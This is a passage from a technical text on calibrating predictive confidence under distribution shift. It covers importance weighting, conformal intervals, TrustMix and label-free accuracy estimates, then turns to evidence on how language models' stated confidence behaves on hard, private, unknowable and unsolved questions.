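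An engineer can check whether label shift holds by weighting the labelled training examples by the estimated ratios and comparing them with the new inputs. If it does, the two should match, apart from sampling error. A new stain would probably cause a mismatch. A clearly negative estimated frequency is another warning that label shift doesn't hold. For example, a network with a false-positive rate of 0.2 can't give only 15% positive predictions under label shift, except by chance.

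Such checks can reject label shift but never confirm it, since covariate shift can produce the same inputs, as with the crowded nuclei. They can also miss a change in how people assign labels. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) studied a new cohort whose annotation standard did not include one of the model's classes. The methods it tested for estimating class frequencies and detecting shift did not reveal this, and the researchers had to learn it from the cohort's documentation.

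Labelling a small random sample of cases is a more direct test. If the true prevalence is 10%, labelling 200 slides gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, without any assumption about the kind of shift. That is precise enough to show that the 23% estimate in the table above is wrong.

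## Can confidence be corrected when the inputs change and no labels are available?

An engineer with only unlabelled inputs from a new setting can still try to correct a network's confidence by reweighting labelled examples from the original setting, lowering confidence on unfamiliar inputs, or estimating the network's new accuracy from its outputs. The same inputs could have different correct answers, so each method needs an assumption in place of labels. Each method can help under some shifts but fail badly under others.

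### Reweighting held-out examples

Under covariate shift, labelled examples held out from the original data can stand in for labelled examples from the new setting, as long as each one counts in proportion to how much more common its input has become. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, show that for any loss $\ell$, such as NLL,

$$E_q\bigl[\ell(x, y)\bigr] = E_p\bigl[w(x)\,\ell(x, y)\bigr] , \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

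In the earlier example, the network gave 0.80 confidence to both pale and dark slides. Dark slides made up 50% of the total at the first hospital and 80% at the second, so the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for pale slides and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for dark ones. The weighted accuracy on the first hospital's slides is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.65 = 0.71, which is the network's accuracy at the second hospital. Minimizing the weighted NLL gives the right temperature, about 1.55, without labels from the second hospital.

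For real images, nobody knows $p(x)$ or $q(x)$. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore train a second classifier to tell original inputs from new ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability $g(x)$ of being original, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{1 - g(x)}{g(x)} .$$

This works only if the two sets of inputs overlap. If the new hospital has a kind of slide that never occurs in the held-out data, no weighting can show how accurate the network is on it. Slides that are rare in the held-out data but common at the new hospital are also a problem, because they need large weights, which can magnify errors in $g$. Park and colleagues assume that no weight exceeds some bound $U$, and prove that the average squared error in the weights is at most $(1 + U)^4$ times the average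 squared error in $g$. With $U = 10$, that factor is 14,641.

Even exact weights have a cost, because a few examples can dominate the average. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted examples a weighted set is worth:

$$\hat n = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} .$$

Suppose 990 of 1,000 held-out slides have a weight of 0.1 and the other 10 have a weight of 90.1. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 81,190, so the effective sample size is about 12. If the network is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its estimated accuracy is about 11 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 equally weighted slides.

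Pampari and Ermon first tested the method on two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10. They changed the mix of classes themselves, so they knew the exact weights. When the ratio changed from 1:4 to 4:1, ordinary temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.124. Weighted temperature scaling lowered it to 0.030, almost as low as the 0.027 they got with labelled data from the new mix.

Estimated weights were much less useful. Pampari and Ermon used Office-Home, which contains artworks, clip art, product images and photographs of 65 kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on another, covering all 12 combinations. The table averages their ECE figures over the 12. Platt scaling here fits a logistic regression to the network's outputs, so it has more parameters than temperature scaling.

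| Data used for recalibration | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Original style, unweighted | 0.134 | 0.096 |
| Original style, weighted | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| New style, with labels | 0.063 | 0.036 |

Weighting helped Platt scaling, which had otherwise made calibration worse. It lowered the ECE of temperature scaling in six of the 12 combinations and raised it in the other six, with no gain on average. Labels from the new style helped far more, but they were needed for between about 730 and 1,330 images.

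Park and colleagues' results varied even more with the shift. For a network trained on USPS, a set of digits from postal mail, and tested on MNIST digits, weighting cut the ECE after temperature scaling from 0.369 to 0.077. For a network trained on MNIST and tested on photographs of house numbers, weighting raised the ECE from 0.103 to 0.255. Few MNIST digits resemble house numbers, so the result depended on a small number of examples whose estimated weights varied widely between runs.

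To increase the overlap, Park and colleagues also train a layer to produce similar features for original and new inputs, and compute the weights from those features. On the house numbers, this lowered the average ECE to 0.086, although it still varied considerably between runs. But inputs with similar features can have different correct labels, since the layer could give dark benign slides features similar to those of pale carcinoma slides.

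Training on similar features is also a standard way to improve a network's accuracy in a new setting. In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) found that networks adapted in such ways were more accurate on Office-Home than unadapted ones but had a higher ECE. Their correction chooses a temperature by minimizing a weighted ECE, with extra steps to limit the bias from badly estimated weights and the variance from large ones.

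### Weighted prediction intervals

The same weights can restore the coverage of conformal prediction. For a regression model, ordinary conformal prediction collects the absolute errors on held-out examples and finds the value that 90% of them don't exceed, with a small correction for sample size. It then adds and subtracts that value from each new estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues replace the equal counts with

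$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)} ,$$

where $x$ is the new input. They sort the held-out errors from smallest to largest and add up the $p_i$ until the total reaches 0.90. The new input's own share, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum, counts as an infinite error. If the weights are exact, the intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is.

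When the held-out data and the new inputs overlap little, the intervals become very wide. If the held-out weights add up to 1,000 and a new input has a weight of 120, the new input's share of the total is 120/1,120, or about 0.107. The held-out errors then have a combined share of only about 0.893, which is below the 0.90 needed for a 90% interval, so the interval is infinitely wide. An infinite interval is useless as a measurement, but it correctly shows that the held-out data contain too few similar examples.

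Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to make some inputs more common, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Under the shift, weighted intervals using the true weights contained it 90.8% of the time, though coverage varied more between trials because the effective sample was smaller.

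The guarantee also requires that the distribution of new inputs doesn't depend on the training data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. A laboratory that uses a model's predictions to choose its next experiments breaks this condition and needs an extended version of the method.

Importance weighting needs no labels, but it assumes that the relation between input and answer hasn't changed and that every kind of new input occurs in the held-out data. Unlabelled inputs can reveal a lack of overlap, because the second classifier will then separate the two sets almost perfectly, but detecting a changed relation requires labels. In the example with an effective sample size of 12, labelling 50 random slides from the new hospital would give about four times as much information without either assumption. An engineer can also combine the original examples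 with labelled examples from the new setting. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) gives the original examples the weight $w(x)$ and the new ones a weight of 1.

### Lowering confidence on unfamiliar inputs

An engineer can also prepare for a shift in advance, without inputs from the new setting. In 2021, Tomani and colleagues proposed altering held-out images at random before fitting the recalibration. Suppose the alterations happen to imitate the second hospital's slides perfectly, and the engineer fits one temperature to equal numbers of original and altered slides.

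| Held-out data | Temperature | ECE, first hospital | ECE, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original slides | 1.36 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Original and altered slides | 2.2 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The new temperature is too high for the first hospital and too low for the second. In practice, the alterations won't match the shift this closely, and Roschewitz and colleagues note that how closely the two match limits the method.

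A temperature that varies from input to input could avoid the compromise. Density-aware calibration, which Tomani and colleagues introduced in 2023, raises the temperature for inputs far from the training data. In simplified form,

$$T(x) = a_0 + \sum_l a_l\, d_l(x) ,$$

where $d_l(x)$ is the distance between the features of $x$ in layer $l$ and those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. The engineer fits the numbers $a_l$ on ordinary held-out data. An unusual slide then gets a flatter set of probabilities, but its top answer stays the same.

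Roschewitz and colleagues added this adjustment to several recalibration methods. It substantially improved calibration on mammograms from a different scanner and made little difference on chest X-rays. On tissue slides with a different stain, it worsened calibration when combined with two of the methods.

Energy-based calibration, by Kim and Kwon (2024), also sets a temperature for each input but uses the raw scores instead of distances. The energy of an input is

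$$F(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} .$$

The tissue network's scores of 4, 2, 0 and 1 have an energy of about −4.2. Subtracting 3 from every score raises the energy to −1.2 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Energy therefore depends on the overall size of the scores, which softmax probabilities don't reflect and which may be lower for unfamiliar images. Kim and Kwon reported the best results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images when they combined their method with density-aware calibration. But the method learns from unrelated images, and in the 2025 comparison it had no significant advantage over temperature scaling that used the same images.

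### TrustMix

Lowering a temperature-scaled confidence is one response to an unfamiliar input, but for a regression model the estimate itself may also need to change. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, mix the network's prediction with a fallback that an engineer chooses in advance:

$$p(y \mid x) = \tau(x)\, p_{\text{network}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - \tau(x)\bigr)\, p_{\text{fallback}}(y \mid x) .$$

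The trust $\tau(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. It can only fall as the input's features move away from the average features of the training data, and it tends to 0 at great distances. The distance accounts for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For regression, the default fallback is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the network's predictions on the training data.

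Suppose a network estimates a tumour's diameter at 40 millimetres with a standard deviation of 1, and the fallback has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5. With a trust of 0.5, the combined mean is 27.5. The variance is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (40 - 15)^2 = 169.25 ,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 13. Most of this uncertainty comes from the gap between the two estimates. The 90% interval widens from about 38.4–41.6 millimetres to 6.1–48.9.

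For classification, TrustMix mixes raw scores in a similar way and shrinks those with higher variance before applying the softmax, so the top answer can change. Ziomek and colleagues fit all the settings by minimizing NLL on ordinary held-out data. This is possible because some held-out examples are more unusual than others, and the network's errors on them indicate how quickly trust should fall as inputs become more unusual. Removing the most unusual held-out examples typically hurt performance under shift much more than removing the same number at random.

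They tested image classifiers on the highest severity of corruption. The table gives the ECE for five of the networks.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Density-aware | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.253 | 0.181 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| VGG, CIFAR-100 | 0.332 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.273 | 0.192 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.132 | 0.069 |
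| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.074 | 0.021 |

TrustMix had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all five rows. But ResNet-152 had a lower ECE with no correction than with TrustMix, which contradicts Ziomek and colleagues' claim that TrustMix's ECE was always the lowest or statistically tied. ResNet-152's ECE was higher on clean images (0.132) than on corrupted ones, so it was probably underconfident to begin with, like the newer image models that Hekler and colleagues studied. TrustMix's NLL was higher than temperature scaling's in every row, though mostly by small amounts, so its lower ECE did not make the probabilities better overall.

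The regression results were similarly mixed. On corrupted photographs of faces, TrustMix lowered the NLL from 8.36 to 1.57 and raised the coverage of 95% intervals from 60% to 83%. On weather data from new stations and periods, it lowered the NLL from 1.64 to 0.24, but coverage fell from 89% to 85% because the intervals became narrower.

Without labels, these methods assume that an input's distance, energy or response to artificial damage predicts errors in the new setting as it did in the held-out data. In Ziomek and colleagues' tests, the rank correlation between distance and the network's error was always positive, but it ranged from 0.49 for faces to 0.08 for the power output of ships. The methods can also overestimate errors, because a harmless change in brightness may alter the features a great deal. They can underestimate errors when the features change too little, as in Lehmann and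 colleagues' tests, where networks for satellite images produced similar features even when clouds hid the ground.

A small labelled sample can test the assumption. An engineer could label 50 of the most familiar slides at the new hospital and 50 of the least familiar, and compare accuracy with corrected confidence in each group. The standard error of the measured accuracy in each group would be at most about 7 percentage points, so the comparison could detect a gap of 25 points but not one of 5.

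### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled inputs

An engineer who can estimate a network's accuracy in a new setting can adjust the network's confidence to match. Raising the temperature until average confidence equals the estimated accuracy removes overconfidence on average, though some groups of predictions may still be miscalibrated.

The simplest estimate is the network's average confidence, but this is right only if the network is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of held-out examples with confidence below it equals the network's error rate:

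$$P_p\bigl(\text{confidence} < t\bigr) = \text{error rate on held-out data} .$$

The engineer chooses a confidence threshold $t$ so that the number of labelled held-out inputs below it equals the number of errors the network makes on them. The predicted accuracy in the new setting is the share of unlabelled inputs with confidence of at least $t$. For example, if a network misclassifies 240 of 1,000 held-out slides, the engineer sets $t$ just above the 240th lowest confidence. If 410 of 1,000 slides from a new hospital fall below $t$, the predicted accuracy is 0.59. The slides below the threshold need not be the ones the network gets wrong, as long as their number matches the number of errors.

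Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues reported that this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods in tests on artificial corruptions, newly collected photographs and unfamiliar subgroups of known classes.

The method would fail for the tissue network at the second hospital. The network's confidences there are the same as at the first, so the same share of slides falls below the threshold. The method would therefore still predict an accuracy of 0.76, although the true accuracy is 0.56.

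The method can fail even when the network stays perfectly calibrated. The network that uses only crowded nuclei is less confident on crowded slides, which make up 60% of the training slides. Its error rate across all training slides is 20%, so the threshold has to fall among the crowded slides. If ties are broken at random, a third of the crowded slides count as below the threshold. At the new clinic only 36% of slides are crowded, so 12% of all slides count as below it and the predicted accuracy is 0.88. The true accuracy is 0.83 under covariate shift and 0.72 under label shift. Average confidence would have given the right answer under covariate shift.

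Disagreement between models provides another estimate of error. When two networks give different answers, at least one must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 30% of slides, their average error rate is at least 15%. This lower bound holds under any shift, as long as each slide has one right answer. Disagreement gives no upper bound, because two networks can agree and both be wrong.

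Turning disagreement into an estimate of the error rate needs a calibration assumption. Suppose that a share $v_k$ of many independently trained networks choose class $k$ for an input, and that class $k$ is right with probability $v_k$ among inputs with the same vote. Then

$$P(\text{a random network is right}) = \sum_k v_k^2 = P(\text{two random networks agree}) .$$

The networks' error rate equals their rate of disagreement if their votes are calibrated in the new setting, but that calibration may not hold under shift. If all the networks learned to use the same scanner's tint, they will agree too often and the estimated error rate will be too low.

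In a less demanding version, the engineer takes many pairs of networks, plots each pair's agreement on the original data against its agreement on the new data, fits a line, and assumes that accuracy follows the same line. If the line is "new = 1.5 × original − 0.6", a network with an original accuracy of 0.90 should have a new accuracy of 0.75. Such a line is plausible for some shifts, because Abe and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary images largely predicts accuracy on shifted ones. Without labels, the engineer can check whether agreement follows a line, but not whether accuracy follows the same one.

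Without labels, all of these estimates have to assume that confidence or agreement still relates to accuracy in the way the method requires. Labelling 200 random slides from the second hospital would measure accuracy there with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, whatever the kind of shift. That is more than precise enough to detect the error in the thresholded estimate of 0.76, which is 20 points too high.

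## Does a language model's confidence fall on unfamiliar questions?

A language model's confidence usually falls on questions it is more likely to get wrong, but less than its accuracy does. Most of the evidence comes from hard questions, and a question can be hard without being unfamiliar. In the test that comes closest to isolating unfamiliarity, recent models gave low confidence to questions that were plainly impossible to answer. Models were often badly overconfident on other tests, where the questions looked answerable but were beyond the models' knowledge or skill.

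### What counts as unfamiliar

Outside researchers can rarely show that a question is unlike a language model's training data, because the data is vast and developers mostly don't disclose it. By contrast, a researcher who trains an image network on CIFAR-10 can look up every training image. Studies of language models use stand-ins for questions known to be unfamiliar, and each stand-in has a weakness.

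| Stand-in for unfamiliar questions | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Private questions that nobody has published | The facts and methods they need may be common in the training data |
| Events after the end of training | A model can often guess them from earlier events |
| Rare facts | Rarity on the web is only a rough guide to rarity in the training data |
| Questions nobody can answer | The wording may reveal that no answer is available |

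Unfamiliarity also differs from difficulty. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers in one's head is familiar but hard, while applying the one-line rule of a newly invented card game is unfamiliar but easy. To separate the two, a researcher could compare familiar and unfamiliar questions that a model answers with equal accuracy. If the model is right 60% of the time on both sets, but its average confidence is 65% on the familiar questions and 85% on the unfamiliar ones, difficulty can't explain the extra overconfidence. Most studies compare sets of questions on which the model's accuracy also differs.

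### Four ways to measure confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a softmax to assign a probability to every possible next token. To measure the model's confidence on a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the answer letters and rescale them to sum to 1. This works less well for free text, where the probability is split among many wordings of the same answer. It is also unreliable if the model reasons in writing first. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out that the probability of the final letter is heavily biased once the written reasoning has named an answer. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the token "true" as the measure of confidence.

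The second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. It works with any model, including commercial ones whose token probabilities are hidden, and most recent studies use it. But the stated number can depend on how the prompt is worded. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, tested OpenAI's o3 on easy school mathematics. When they also asked the model to explain its confidence score, its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, although its accuracy hardly changed and it didn't give the explanation.

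A third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers are the same, the confidence is 0.70. Every repetition adds compute, and Han and colleagues considered the 100-fold increase from resampling too much for hard reasoning questions. As with ensembles fine-tuned from one checkpoint, all the answers come from the same pretrained weights, so an error learned in training can appear in every one of them.

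Finally, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations $h$:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}} .$$

Researchers fit the probe's parameters $w$ and $b$ on questions where they know whether the model answered correctly. A probe can only use differences in the activations, so it may fail on an unfamiliar question for the same reason that last-layer methods can fail for image networks.

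These methods can give four different numbers for one answer, so a claim that a model is overconfident applies only to the method that produced the number.

### What instruction tuning changed

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training. On new kinds, they were still somewhat useful but poorly calibrated.

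That work used large pretrained models, which learn to continue text. Developers turn such a base model into a chat assistant by instruction tuning, which trains it further on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how instruction tuning affects calibration by testing six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table shows averages of the results. The ECE here is calculated from the probabilities of all four options, not only the top answer.

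| Version of the model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1 | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, without the chat format | 71.8 | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, with the chat format | 72.9 | 0.220 |

Instruction tuning made the models slightly more accurate and much worse calibrated. The chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant, made calibration slightly worse still. OpenAI had reported a similar loss of calibration for GPT-4 in 2023. Preference training is one likely cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that its reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

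Fine-tuning can also affect what a model writes when it doesn't know the answer. In 2024, Kang and others extended their work on drift towards a constant to language models. They found that on unfamiliar questions, a fine-tuned model tends to imitate the responses it was trained to give to other questions it knew little about. If those responses were definite statements, the model makes definite statements too, whether or not they are true, but training it to respond "I don't know" to such questions makes it give that answer more often. A fluent, specific answer may therefore reflect the style of the fine-tuning examples and not any knowledge of the subject.

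### Higher confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gave it. They showed each model a question and one of its four options, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and then asked how likely that option was to be correct. Models were more confident in the same option when it appeared as their own reply, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 when they stated a percentage, and 27 when they chose from words ranging from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

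The models were better calibrated when the answer seemed to come from the user, with an average ECE 0.10 to 0.26 lower, depending on the method. Part of this gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers asked about all four options in turn. Three of the four are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence across the board will improve the ECE. But the average ECE was also 0.06 to 0.18 lower on three sets of open questions, which had no options. On school mathematics, Qwen's 30-billion-parameter model showed hardly any difference.

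A user can apply the remedy without retraining the model by pasting its answer into a new message and asking how likely that answer is to be correct. This reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Only one of the four options can be correct, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. The 
confidences totaled between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user.

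These results mean that part of a chat model's overconfidence is unrelated to what the model was trained on. They aren't evidence about unfamiliar questions, because both conditions used the same questions.

### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence as a probability on several sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. The models tended to be overconfident on logic questions from law school admission tests, where they averaged 59% accuracy, but all but the smallest model were consistently underconfident on easy science questions and reading comprehension. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s.

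Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test that changes difficulty alone. In LifeEval, a model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It then guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the right probability. For a guess of $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

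$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i ,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that this person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before the next birthday.

| Margin | Average confidence (%) | Actual probability (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2 | 9.6 | −24.6 |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5 | 92.0 | +11.5 |

From the easiest to the hardest versions, the probability of success fell by 82 points, but confidence fell by only 46. If confidence varies linearly with success rate between these two results, the model goes from underconfident to overconfident when its success rate falls below about 66%.

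Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does when difficulty changes. Image networks showed a similar pattern on corrupted images. In Zamyatin and colleagues' test, the ensemble's accuracy fell by 38 points and its confidence by about 17.

The models also differed widely from the average. For each model, the researchers measured how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully follows difficulty and 1 means that confidence doesn't change with it. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, scored 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.053. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six, although both groups guessed almost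 equally well.

LifeEval varies the difficulty of its questions but not their familiarity. Every question has the same form, and the models may well have seen the life tables in training. If models are overconfident whenever their accuracy is low, difficulty alone may explain their overconfidence in other tests where the questions are unfamiliar and accuracy is low.

### Private and unknowable questions

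ConfidenceBench, from *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing unfamiliarity. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories, which one of the researchers wrote by hand and kept private. The categories are moving objects, precise arithmetic, particular words in well-known books (such as the fifth word of a chapter), and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The team asked 15 models for an answer and a probability, and ran the whole test three times.

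| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.758 | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 |

(The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question.)

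On unknowable questions, the models stated low confidence, often exactly 25%. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by far the worst calibrated overall, was slightly underconfident on them. This is the best evidence in the study that confidence falls when a model lacks the information, but it has two weaknesses. The prompt defined 25% as guessing randomly among four options, so a model only had to recognize that a question was unanswerable and repeat the number. The models also guessed right far more often than one time in four, while the human volunteer was right 28% of the time. The models must therefore have gotten some information from the options, but they didn't raise their confidence to reflect it.

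The book questions were a harder test of self-knowledge because they look answerable. A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, but a model may still be unable to recall the fifth word of chapter seven. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these questions and on those about moving objects. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%. A familiar subject may therefore be riskier than an unfamiliar one if the model lacks the particular detail.

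ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than random guessing at 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875. That comparison is harsh on the models. A random guesser is wrong three times in four, so its results are easier to predict than those of a model with 60 or 70% accuracy, which lowers the uncertainty term of the Brier score. A fairer rival would be a model that has the same accuracy and always states that accuracy as its confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this rival would score 0.694 × 0.306 = 0.212, almost the same as the model's actual 0.213. By that standard, only Flash-Lite's probabilities were much worse than a constant.

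### Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of expert-level questions and reported that the leading models of the time had low accuracy and poor calibration. The test's final version has 2,500 questions, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. The developers measure calibration by the RMS calibration error of the models' stated confidence percentages. The first two rows below come from Han and colleagues, and the rest from Scale AI's figures for February 2026, as listed in a wiki article also called *Humanity's Last Exam*.

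| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 |

Models have improved since, but the errors are still large. In late November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. The second had 46.5% accuracy and an error of only 20%. The leaderboard listed no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, in fourth place, and the errors for the other seven models in the top ten ranged from 38% to 57%.

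A low calibration error on this test doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. When Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100, its calibration error rose only from 34% to 36%. o3's more confident answers were not clearly more accurate. Its calibration error was lower than o1's mainly because its average confidence was 55%, compared with 93% for o1.

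The same comparison is possible for the newer models. If confidence is uniformly random and accuracy is $a$ at every level of confidence, the RMS error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} - a + a^2} .$$

For accuracies between 36% and 55%, this formula gives a calibration error of 29 to 32%. It may be somewhat too high, since it gives 41% for o3 and the measured value is 36%. Eight of the nine leading models with a published calibration error would have had a smaller error if they had stated random numbers as their confidence. The exception had an error of 20%.

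The exam can't show whether unfamiliarity causes the overconfidence. The organizers accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance on a multiple-choice version. This selection makes those models look overconfident, just as ImageNet-A does for the network whose mistakes were used to build it. Newer models are less affected, though they may share some of the older models' errors. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate measured overconfidence, because some confident right answers are marked wrong. According to the wiki article, FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

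Large gaps between confidence and accuracy also appear on tests where accuracy is high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to almost all its answers. For those answers, its average confidence was 98.5% and its accuracy was 82.9%. When the evidence was buried, the figures were 98.4% and 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was not buried and mildly overconfident when it was. Leading models from the same year can therefore differ greatly in calibration, so a result for one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

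### Problems nobody had solved

An open mathematical conjecture is unfamiliar in the sense that no solution exists for a model to have memorized. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used conjectures in geometric analysis, a field several of them work in. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on the problems for almost three weeks, with access to the web and calculation software. The team checked the model's solutions with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, although some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet cover.

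After removing problems that were already solved or badly stated, the researchers had 87 left. The model solved 9.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The average stated probability was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103, which gives an ECE of 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for stating 0.5 on every problem and 0.093 for stating the actual success rate on every problem.

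The stated probabilities were more useful for ranking the problems. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the probabilities to decide what to try first, but not how much time to set aside. The ranking result is imprecise, though, because the model solved only nine problems, and some of the problems were closely related.

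Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof. Its most confident prediction was 90%, but that attempt ended in inequalities it couldn't prove. The model also gave no sign when it lacked knowledge. Other people had already solved six of the 100 problems, and the model listed five of those as open.

How far this result applies depends partly on how the model chose the problems. It kept only those it rated at 0.5 or higher, so to be calibrated it would have needed to solve at least half of them. This selection would not make a model look overconfident if it were calibrated at every level of confidence, because it would solve half of the problems it rated at 0.5. But if a model's estimates are too high on some problems and too low on others, keeping only the problems with high estimates favors those it overestimates. The conjectures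 are also extremely hard, so the study can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. On LifeEval, models were overconfident by 25 points on a familiar task when success was about as unlikely.

### Familiar questions with less evidence

Confidence should also fall when a model has less information about a question. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this with 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash first received up to 18 still frames from each video, then only 6. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and its token probabilities also changed little. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't track how much visual information it received.

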